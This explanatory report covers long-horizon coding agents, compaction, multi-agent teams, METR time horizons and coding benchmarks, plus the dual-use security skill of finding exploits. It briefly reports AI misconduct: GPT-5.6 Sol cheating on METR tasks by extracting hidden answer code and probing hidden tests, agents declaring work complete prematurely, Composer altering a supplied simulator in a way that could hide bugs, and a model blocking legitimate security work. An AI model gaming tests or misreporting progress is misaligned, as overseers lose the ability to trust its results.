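# Long-horizon coding models: how they convert software at scale, and the cybersecurity risks that come with the skill

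## What long-horizon coding models are and why attackers could use them

A long-horizon coding model is an AI system that can carry one software task through hundreds or thousands of dependent steps, often over hours or days. It is built on a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with extra training on programming work. People use these models to add features to large programs, trace faults, and increasingly translate whole programs from one programming language into another, including programs of a million lines. The models have also become good at finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them, so their developers now limit who may use them for that purpose.

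Length alone makes such tasks hard. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors would finish 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Real steps aren't independent, and many errors are harmless, but the calculation shows why long tasks depend so heavily on catching and repairing mistakes.

### The agent loop

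A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The software around the model, called a harness, does those things for it. Together, the model and harness form a coding agent, which reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results on its own.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and a note of the agent's working folder and its permissions there. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.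 This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. The file isn't in the model's prompt yet, so the model outputs a command to print it. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt. Some steps later, the model reports that it has added the diagram. The user replies that something is missing from it, and the loop starts again with the new message added to the end of the entire history.

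For most programming work, the agent repeatedly reads some code, edits it, runs it and inspects the result. An error message becomes more text in the next prompt, and the model can respond to it as it would to anything a person had typed. The closing message may be the least important thing the agent produces, since, as Bolin points out, the main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine.

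The prompt keeps growing, though, and a model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, often only part of a word, and the limit is called the context window. An agent may make hundreds of tool requests before it finishes, enough to fill the window, so harnesses commonly make room by compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary.

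Older programming aids have no such loop. Code completion suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chatbot can write a whole function in response to a single request, but without tools it cannot run the code. The programmer does the harness's work by pasting the function into the program, running it, and giving the chatbot any error message.

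Handing that job to software is only worthwhile if the model is right often enough. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the developer Willison (2026) writes that models reached this point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 family. Until then, Willison had corrected the agent so often that it did not clearly save time. Afterwards, the default result was generally right. This is one programmer's experience with everyday problems, so it is weak evidence about tasks that last for days.

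### Migrations

A migration moves existing software to another language, framework, version or tool while keeping its behaviour. Organisations migrate because few people still know an old language, because a supplier has stopped maintaining something they depend on, or because a newer language rules out a whole class of mistakes. Moving from C to Rust is a common example of the last reason.

C is a language from the 1970s that leaves the management of memory to the programmer. This function builds a greeting:

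```c
/* The caller must free() the result. */
char *greeting(const char *name) {
    size_t size = strlen(name) + 8;
    char *text = malloc(size);
    if (text != NULL)
        snprintf(text, size, "Hello, %s", name);
    return text;
}
```

The function calls `malloc` to reserve a block of memory, writes the greeting into it, and returns the block's address to the caller. C never releases that block automatically, so the caller of `greeting` has to call `free` once it has finished with the text. Only the comment on the first line records this requirement. If the caller doesn't free the block, the memory stays reserved, and a server that runs for months may eventually run out. Using the address after freeing the block is a worse mistake, because something else may occupy that memory by then.

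In Rust the function is shorter:

```rust
fn greeting(name: &str) -> String {
    format!("Hello, {name}")
}
```

A Rust `String` has exactly one owner at any time. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, keeps track of that owner and inserts the instruction to release the memory at the point where the owner goes out of use. If the programmer writes code that would use the text after its release, the compiler rejects it. (Rust has an `unsafe` mode that lifts some of these checks, and large programs usually contain some of it.)

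The harder work comes after rewriting the function. Every caller elsewhere in the program contains a call to `free` that must be removed, and the two versions behave slightly differently. The C version accepts any sequence of bytes as a name, while the Rust version accepts only UTF-8 text, so a customer name from an old database might work in the C version and fail in the Rust one. If memory runs out, the C version returns an empty address and the caller can handle the failure, whereas the Rust version normally stops the whole program. Somebody has to decide whether either difference matters. A large program has many thousands of functions that depend on one another like this. Coding agents have taken on work at that scale, including the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser.

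### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Many flaws, such as a misspelt menu item, are not vulnerabilities, but a program that uses memory after releasing it often has one. If an attacker can fill the freed block with data they chose, the program will treat that data as its own, and in bad cases the attacker can then make the program run commands.

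An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Developing one can take a lot of skilled work, because modern operating systems and browsers have defences meant to make vulnerabilities useless to attackers. Many vulnerabilities never have a public exploit.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so there is no patch for it. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it. Publishing a patch does not end the danger, because some users install it late or never, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

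A dual-use skill can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities and also write exploits, partly because a working exploit shows that a flaw is serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a general model, reports that the model found and used two zero-days while OpenAI was measuring how well it could build exploits. OpenAI began disclosing both to the software's maintainers, who could use that knowledge to fix the flaws, but a criminal who had it first could have used it to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* calls cybersecurity capabilities "inherently dual-use", and in this example it is hard to see how a developer could train a model to have only the legitimate skill.

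### Why the same skills serve a migration and an attack

To port the greeting function, an agent has to follow the returned address through every file that touches it and establish where the program frees the memory. It would have to do the same tracing to find a place where the program uses the memory after freeing it. In both jobs, the agent then builds the program, runs it on awkward inputs, reads the crash report and forms a new guess. Most guesses are wrong, so the agent must drop a failed approach, remember that it failed and try another, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent that can read a large codebase, run many commands and recover from failure therefore has much of what an attack requires, whether or not anyone meant to train it for attacking.

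OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (18 December 2025) describes the model as better at long tasks and large code changes such as migrations, and significantly stronger in cybersecurity. OpenAI claimed that the model could keep iterating without losing track when plans changed or attempts failed. It also reported that its general gains had carried over into security. One of its main security tests is a set of professional-level challenges in which the solver must break a system to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that scores on this test jumped with each of three successive models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

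All three are coding models, which fits the idea of a shared skill, but the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the gain came from programming practice and how much from security material in the training. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its security abilities, is better evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

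The December presentation also described one real search for flaws. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, was using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used library for building web pages. MacPherson first showed the model the published repair and asked what flaw it fixed. When neither that nor a larger number of repeated prompts worked, MacPherson guided the agent through a security researcher's usual routine of setting up a private test copy, reasoning about where an attacker might get in, and bombarding the copy with malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing. The agent found unexpected behaviour, which within a week led to the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities. MacPherson reported them to the React team.

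Success here depended largely on persistence after failure, as it does in a migration. It also depended on MacPherson, who chose each change of approach, so the episode is evidence of what a late-2025 model could do with an expert guiding it, not on its own. Unlike someone migrating software, someone attacking a live system may have no source code to read, and defenders may notice the attempt and stop it. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which its safety rules require stronger safeguards, but said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

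### From specialist coding models to general ones

Over the following year, OpenAI extended this ability from specialist coding models to general ones. The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes that model, released in November 2025, as the company's first trained to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in a single task. GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to which OpenAI applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out. In March, GPT-5.4 brought the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex into OpenAI's main line of general models. By September, GPT-6 Astra, which also fills in online forms and makes slides, had met the company's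 "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the one above High.

OpenAI's current models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) describes both as models for agentic coding and for code review, which means finding mistakes in code before it goes into use. In early testing, GitHub found that Sol caught nearly twice as many real issues in review as GPT-6.1 Sol. This skill is useful to software teams, but it could also help attackers, who often begin by finding mistakes in other people's code.

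Long tasks still go wrong in odd ways. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, quotes the reviewer Theo Browne, who asked Astra to make a new video game level. Two hours in, the model stopped for a decision on which of two obscure file names one of its helper agents should use for its video clips.

Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November 2026 for demanding reasoning and long-horizon work. A cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, has handled long-running coding since September. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also list Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. Anthropic supplies it only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. Willison described the first public Fable, in June, as a "defanged Mythos" that would solve most problems but actively blocked security work.

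## Keeping a model on course through a long task

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects its mistakes has a 13% chance of finishing 200 steps without an error. If running tests and reading error messages lets it catch and fix nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing with no errors left rises to 82%.

For a task of *n* steps, an error rate *e* and checks that catch a share *c* of the errors, the chance of a clean finish is

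(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With the same checks, the chance of success at 1,000 steps is only 37%. To bring it back to 82%, the checks could miss only one error in fifty instead of one in ten. A longer task therefore needs better checking, even if the agent's error rate per step stays the same.

The formula assumes independent errors, but an agent that misreads a requirement at step 5 will repeat the mistake wherever that requirement matters, so real errors cluster. For the same average error rate, more runs therefore finish with no errors, while the runs that do go wrong contain many. Repeated misunderstandings also weaken the checks, because an agent that has misunderstood what a function should do will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

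Training can make a model better at recovering from mistakes. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team planted bugs in working programs and kept only those that made existing tests fail. This gave the team about 800,000 practice tasks that a computer could grade. The model learned from the results of running its code.

Checks are of little use, though, if the agent has forgotten what it was supposed to build. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a web browser, and told it to keep going whenever it stopped. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model could write good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details and often announced success when it was nowhere near finished.

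### Compaction

Current context windows range from about 200,000 tokens to just over a million, which is somewhat longer than *War and Peace*. A program of a million lines would be roughly ten million tokens, and the output of every command the agent runs also takes up space in the window.

Most harnesses therefore compact the history into a summary once it reaches a set number of tokens. This threshold has to be below the window size to leave room for the model to write the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems in practice compact well before the window is full to avoid "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. A fixed threshold can trigger compaction at a bad moment, such as the middle of a delicate repair. *AutoCompact* (2026) therefore lets the model request compaction once it has finished a stage of the work.

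The model is typically prompted to write its summary as a handoff note. In *RECAP* (2026), the note covers current progress, key observations and possible next steps. The harness then starts a new context that contains only the original task, word for word, and the note. Anything the note leaves out is lost, including the files the agent read, command output, and failed attempts and why they failed. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old note and what has happened since, so a detail has to survive every round to reach the end of the task. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five.

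An agent porting the greeting function from C to Rust might discover that some names in an old customer database aren't valid UTF-8 and decide to convert them when the program loads them. The summary "greeting function ported, tests pass" would be accurate but would omit this decision. When the agent reached the loading code 300 steps later, it would have no reason to write the conversion.

The agent also has no way to notice the gap, because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect such errors from the shortened context alone. Before the agent resumes, the method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) checks whether each entry in a new summary came from tool output or from notes it had already accepted, and deletes reasoning that came from neither. That would keep a guess from being treated as a fact, but it wouldn't restore the customer names.

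Two experiments from November 2026 produced different results on how much damage compaction does. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models cut the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent finish from there. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

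Coding tasks held up better than the rest, at about 74%, and later interruptions did less harm. Agents finished 64.0% of coding tasks when interrupted at the quarter mark and 86.1% when interrupted at three quarters. In web research, later interruptions did more harm, with success falling from 52.9% to 34.6%. A coding agent's progress is largely in the files it has edited, which compaction doesn't change, whereas a research agent's findings are mostly in its history. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving coding agents no summary. Agents that continued from the partly finished code at the three-quarter mark still succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% when they restarted from the original code. At the quarter mark, agents without a summary did slightly better (66.7%) than agents with one.

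Some failed runs used up their actions, and others stopped too early. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done, which uses up its remaining actions. The summary had presented an open question as settled in 57% of the runs that stopped too early, compared with 46% of the runs that used up their actions.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage from compaction. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, and compared keeping the whole history with compacting it at a low threshold, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Success rates changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. When the agents had to compact after every action, Opus 4.5's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, went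 from 70.0% to 70.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 84.4% to 82.4%.

The two results probably differ because of what the agents could do after losing their history. Chen and colleagues allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so an agent that spent two actions re-reading a file could fail for that reason alone. Some of those runs might have failed even with the full history. Belcak and colleagues didn't limit their agents to the length of an earlier run. Compaction seems to do little harm when a coding agent can look up what it has lost. But these were small jobs. The coding histories in CompAct-Bench averaged 8,800 tokens, which an ordinary harness wouldn't need to compact, and GPT-5.6 Sol's median run on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 18,000. A migration that lasts for days may go through far more rounds of compaction and involve more decisions that aren't recorded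 in any file.

### Training the model to summarise

In both experiments, the models summarised in response to a written instruction. Cursor instead made summarising part of the reinforcement learning it used to train its coding model, Composer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well.

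*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Composer is trained to summarize its own work. Composer works on a task until its context reaches a fixed length. The harness then inserts a request for a summary and gives the model some scratch space to think before writing it. Composer continues from the summary, together with a few facts such as the state of its plan, the tasks that remain and the number of summaries so far. It may repeat this several times on a hard task. The final score applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries. Summaries that omit vital information tend to lead to failure, so training makes them less likely.

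Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned instruction, which was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. The tuned instruction's summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's instruction was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000. On Cursor's own test of hard programming tasks, the trained summaries halved the error caused by compaction at context limits of both 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. That error may have been small to begin with, since the news site aigazine gives scores of 47.9 for the trained method and 46.7 for the tuned instruction at the 80,000-token limit. If those figures are right, the saving in tokens is more impressive than the reduction in error.

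In one run, Composer had to get the game Doom working on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens of history into a summary of about 1,000, listing the goal, what it had built, the errors it had fixed and where the files were. It noted that no picture had ever appeared and that the program kept ending in the same place, and it listed what to try next. It also recorded that it had changed the simulator supplied by the user, and that one of the changes could hide bugs. A summary such as "simulator running, graphics in progress" would have been much less useful for continuing the work. Composer solved the problem after 170 turns.

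Using the final score to train summaries is imprecise. The effect of any one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries, as *RECAP* explains, so a good summary is penalized if a careless edit after it makes the run fail. *AutoCompact* first gives the model more specific guidance. A judge corrects the timing of its compactions, the summaries and the actions just after them, and the model learns from the corrected runs before reinforcement learning begins. Training may also tie the skill to one harness. The Qwen team found that coding models trained on runs from one harness didn't transfer strongly to others, though it wasn't testing summaries.

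### Notes, task lists and larger windows

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction must eventually fail. An agent tosses a coin repeatedly and later has to report the result of one particular toss. As the tosses accumulate, a summary of limited length can't hold every result. Their solution is to save the whole history in a file and give the agent a tool for searching it.

A coding agent can also keep the requirements, a list of finished and unfinished tasks, and decisions with their reasons in files. A line such as "convert old customer names to UTF-8 on loading" would remain available after any number of compactions, provided that the agent reopens the file. Somebody has to choose what goes in, because a file that records everything will fill the context window just as the history did. An agent that relies on an old note may also follow a plan it has since dropped. Lin's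 team told its agents to rewrite their notes file frequently instead of adding to the end.

A larger context window postpones the problem but costs more to run. Most models use the whole context to generate each new token, so tokens late in a long context cost more to produce. Belcak and colleagues found that serving three open-weight models with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much per generated token. Users seldom see the difference because suppliers usually quote the same price per token regardless of context length.

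Loading everything into the window doesn't reliably give better answers either. Belcak and colleagues also compared loading whole texts with leaving them in files for the agent to search, using seven sets of questions about long texts. Searching scored from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher. Some of the texts were longer than Opus 4.5's window, which may explain part of the larger gains. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long context. One such task might be finding a fault that shows only when the agent compares many distant parts of a program at once, since the agent may not know what to search for.

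### Dividing the work among agents

Giving each agent only part of the task also keeps contexts small. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a C compiler in Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model fees, and the resulting 100,000-line compiler can compile the Linux kernel for three families of processor.

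Agents that work in parallel need a way to divide the work. For the browser project, Lin first gave all the agents equal roles and one shared file for claiming work. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't edit it at once. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. The agents also tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

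Lin's team then introduced a lead agent, with a separate judge to decide whether the work was finished. Agents seemed fairly good at finishing what they were told to do, so the team later removed the judge for simplicity. They had the lead plan the work as well as assign tasks, review code and combine the results. The lead began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin attributed these problems to the lead having too many jobs at once.

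The design that lasted separates planning from coding. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can assign part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the repository (the project's code and its history). When it finishes, it sends the planner a note on what it did, what it found, and where it departed from the instructions. Workers never communicate with one another. The browser project ran this way for a week, and at its peak the agents made about 1,000 commits (recorded changes) an hour.

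This fits what Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports about agents more generally. They work together efficiently when each treats the others as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, but they struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

Lin's team also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, the error rate stayed low and steady, but the code needed a clean-up before any release. That was a reasonable trade-off for an experimental browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use, but even a low error rate might be unacceptable when migrating a payment system.

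### Strong planners and cheap workers

Once planning is a separate job, a different model can do it. Lin (2026) tested this in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* by having teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from 835 pages of documentation. The agents didn't know about the test suite that would be used to grade their work.

Lin tried four combinations of models, and with Cursor's new harness all four eventually passed every test. The run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565. The run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Only $411 of that went to the workers, though they handled the vast majority of the tokens. The run with the more powerful Claude Fable 5 as planner cost substantially more than the Opus 4.8 run. Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens, but its workers used several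 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers did.

These are single runs by a company that sells one of the models. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Still, an eightfold difference in cost is hard to attribute to chance. A plausible explanation is that detailed instructions from a good planner leave the workers few hard decisions. But the workers will also carry out a plan that is wrong.

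The harness mattered at least as much as the choice of models. Lin also ran the job on an older version of the harness, with Grok 4.5 in both roles. The agents made 68,000 commits in about two hours, some 70 times the pace of the same model on the new harness, and Lin had to pause the run. Most of the activity was agents interfering with one another. They had hit more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents' changes to the same code can't be combined automatically, and 1,173 different agents had edited a single file. Planners with no information about one another had created three separate SQL packages. On the new harness, the agents hit fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and by then the database passed 80% of the tests.

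Cursor had replaced Git, the usual tool for recording and combining programmers' changes, with its own system, which handles about 1,000 commits a second and helps agents coordinate. Some of the improvement didn't show in the test scores. With Fable 5 as planner, agents eventually passed every test on both harnesses, but they wrote 64,305 lines of database code on the old harness and 9,908 on the new one.

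### A thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by the largest of these teams. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with a researcher directing them. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of what remained to be proved and which pieces were ready to work on. Anthropic says the platform also kept a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could find and reuse one another's results.

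*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers shared an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Each had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

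The second team had advantages unrelated to its database, so the comparison doesn't show that an ordinary database works better than a purpose-built platform. The team ran on a newer model and started with 47 results that the first team had already proved. Anthropic had also given it a list of 60 statements to prove, so part of the planning was done. A proof in Lean is also about the best case for a long task, because the computer rejects any faulty step and *c* in the formula comes close to 1. Agents translating a program usually have to rely on tests, which can miss errors that nobody thought to test for.

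Better organisation hasn't eliminated the models' recurring faults. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice on what to do when the model stops before finishing the work or repeats existing code instead of merging it.

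## Measuring how much work a model can finish alone

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had worked on one task for over seven hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the model had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a skilled person about 80 minutes. Both figures can be true, because an agent can run for a long time without getting much done.

People often confuse four quantities when they make claims about long tasks: how long the agent ran, how long a skilled person would need, how large the change was, and how often such attempts succeed.

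Running time depends on the speed of the model, the number of agents and how long they wait for other programs. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. This figure measures how much the agents ran, and they could have spent some of that time on work that nobody kept.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Microsoft has used GitHub's Copilot coding agent on .NET, its platform for running programs. One change removed obsolete build settings from 112 files and deleted 2,404 lines. Stephen Toub, the engineer who requested it, thought it would have taken a couple of hours by hand. Another change corrected one line in the code that searches text for patterns, but Toub might have needed a whole day to find that line.

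A success rate requires someone to count the failures too. A company that announces one impressive run may have made many others.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) combines human time and success rate in one measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against task length:

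*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8, which is *h* / 4^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models of February and March 2026. These give a β of two thirds. On the same curve, the chance of finishing a 40-hour task is 31%, and the chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks of about 44 seconds or less. The 44-second figure is an illustration, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks. But it shows that someone who needs the agent to be right nearly every time can rely on it only for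 tasks far shorter than 12 hours.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate still varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with that last group.

To count as long, a task must also have parts that depend on one another. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Some of a migration can be split in the same way. If agents can translate most files separately, converting a million lines may demand less of a model than fixing a difficult fault in a small program. A migration is a long task because of the decisions that connect the files, such as which function must release a block of memory.

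The human times come from people who are new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Somebody who knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

### The latest horizons and their limits

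In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January of that year, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record, or less than fourfold growth a year.

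The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be expensive, and some of them would fail. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on the older set of tasks were unreliable. That set had few tasks that the best models still failed, too few to locate the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

The trend seems more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether stronger professionals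 had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time might be affected too.

The same proportional increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily as task length multiplied further. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

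### Cheating and contamination

A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. Depending on how METR counted these attempts, the same runs gave three very different horizons:

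| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate.

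Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. It raises scores without any cheating during the test, because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. It is hard to avoid in software because so much code is public, including SQLite, the database that Lin's agents rebuilt. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only suppliers that agree not to retain the data.

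### Building a whole product

In late 2025, developers often quoted scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents make changes to existing repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they complete tasks at a command line. SWE-Marathon has 20 longer tasks, in which agents reproduce software libraries, copy complete web applications or make algorithms faster.

Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) extended it in *SWE-Marathon-Ext* with 12 business products that agents must build from an empty folder. They chose this because an agent that edits an existing repository inherits many decisions, such as how to handle time zones or duplicate records. The agent gets only a written specification of a product such as Calendly, which schedules meetings, or Shopify, which runs online shops.

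Experts wrote a reference solution for each product and two sets of hidden checks. One set has between 39 and 187 automatic tests of the program behind the website. For the other, a separate AI agent opens the finished website in a browser and tries to use it as a customer would. Eight models each built every product three times, and the researchers published these average scores in August 2026:

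| Model | Overall | Automatic tests | Browser checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

Fewer than three in four products may have worked despite the score of 74%, because a single failed check may concern something the product can't do without. In 22 of the 24 Shopify builds, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last item in stock. In 16 of the 24 Calendly builds, two people could book the same slot. In 18 of the 24 copies of the design program Figma, users could open other people's private workspaces, which is also a security vulnerability.

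Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models are much better at standard features such as logging in than at the difficult feature each product depends on. The Shopify and Calendly failures support this, but one of their charts probably exaggerates the difference. It compares each product's best and worst groups of tests, which guarantees some gap. For HubSpot, Notion and Zapier, the worst score equals the score for using the product in a browser, so an unusable interface may explain the low score better than the difficult feature does.

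The two sets of checks caught different faults. GPT-5.5's versions of HubSpot, which tracks a company's customers, passed about 85% of the automatic tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach features that existed in the code. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs sometimes showed an action as successful on the screen without saving the change.

### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Benchmarks leave out the people who decide whether to accept the code. Microsoft's dotnet/runtime repository, which contains the core of .NET, has about 14 million lines, and millions of developers depend on it. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, its maintainers asked the Copilot agent for 878 changes. They merged 535 into the main code and closed 253 without merging, while 90 were still open. The success rate among the 788 decided changes was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for changes by Microsoft's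 own staff.

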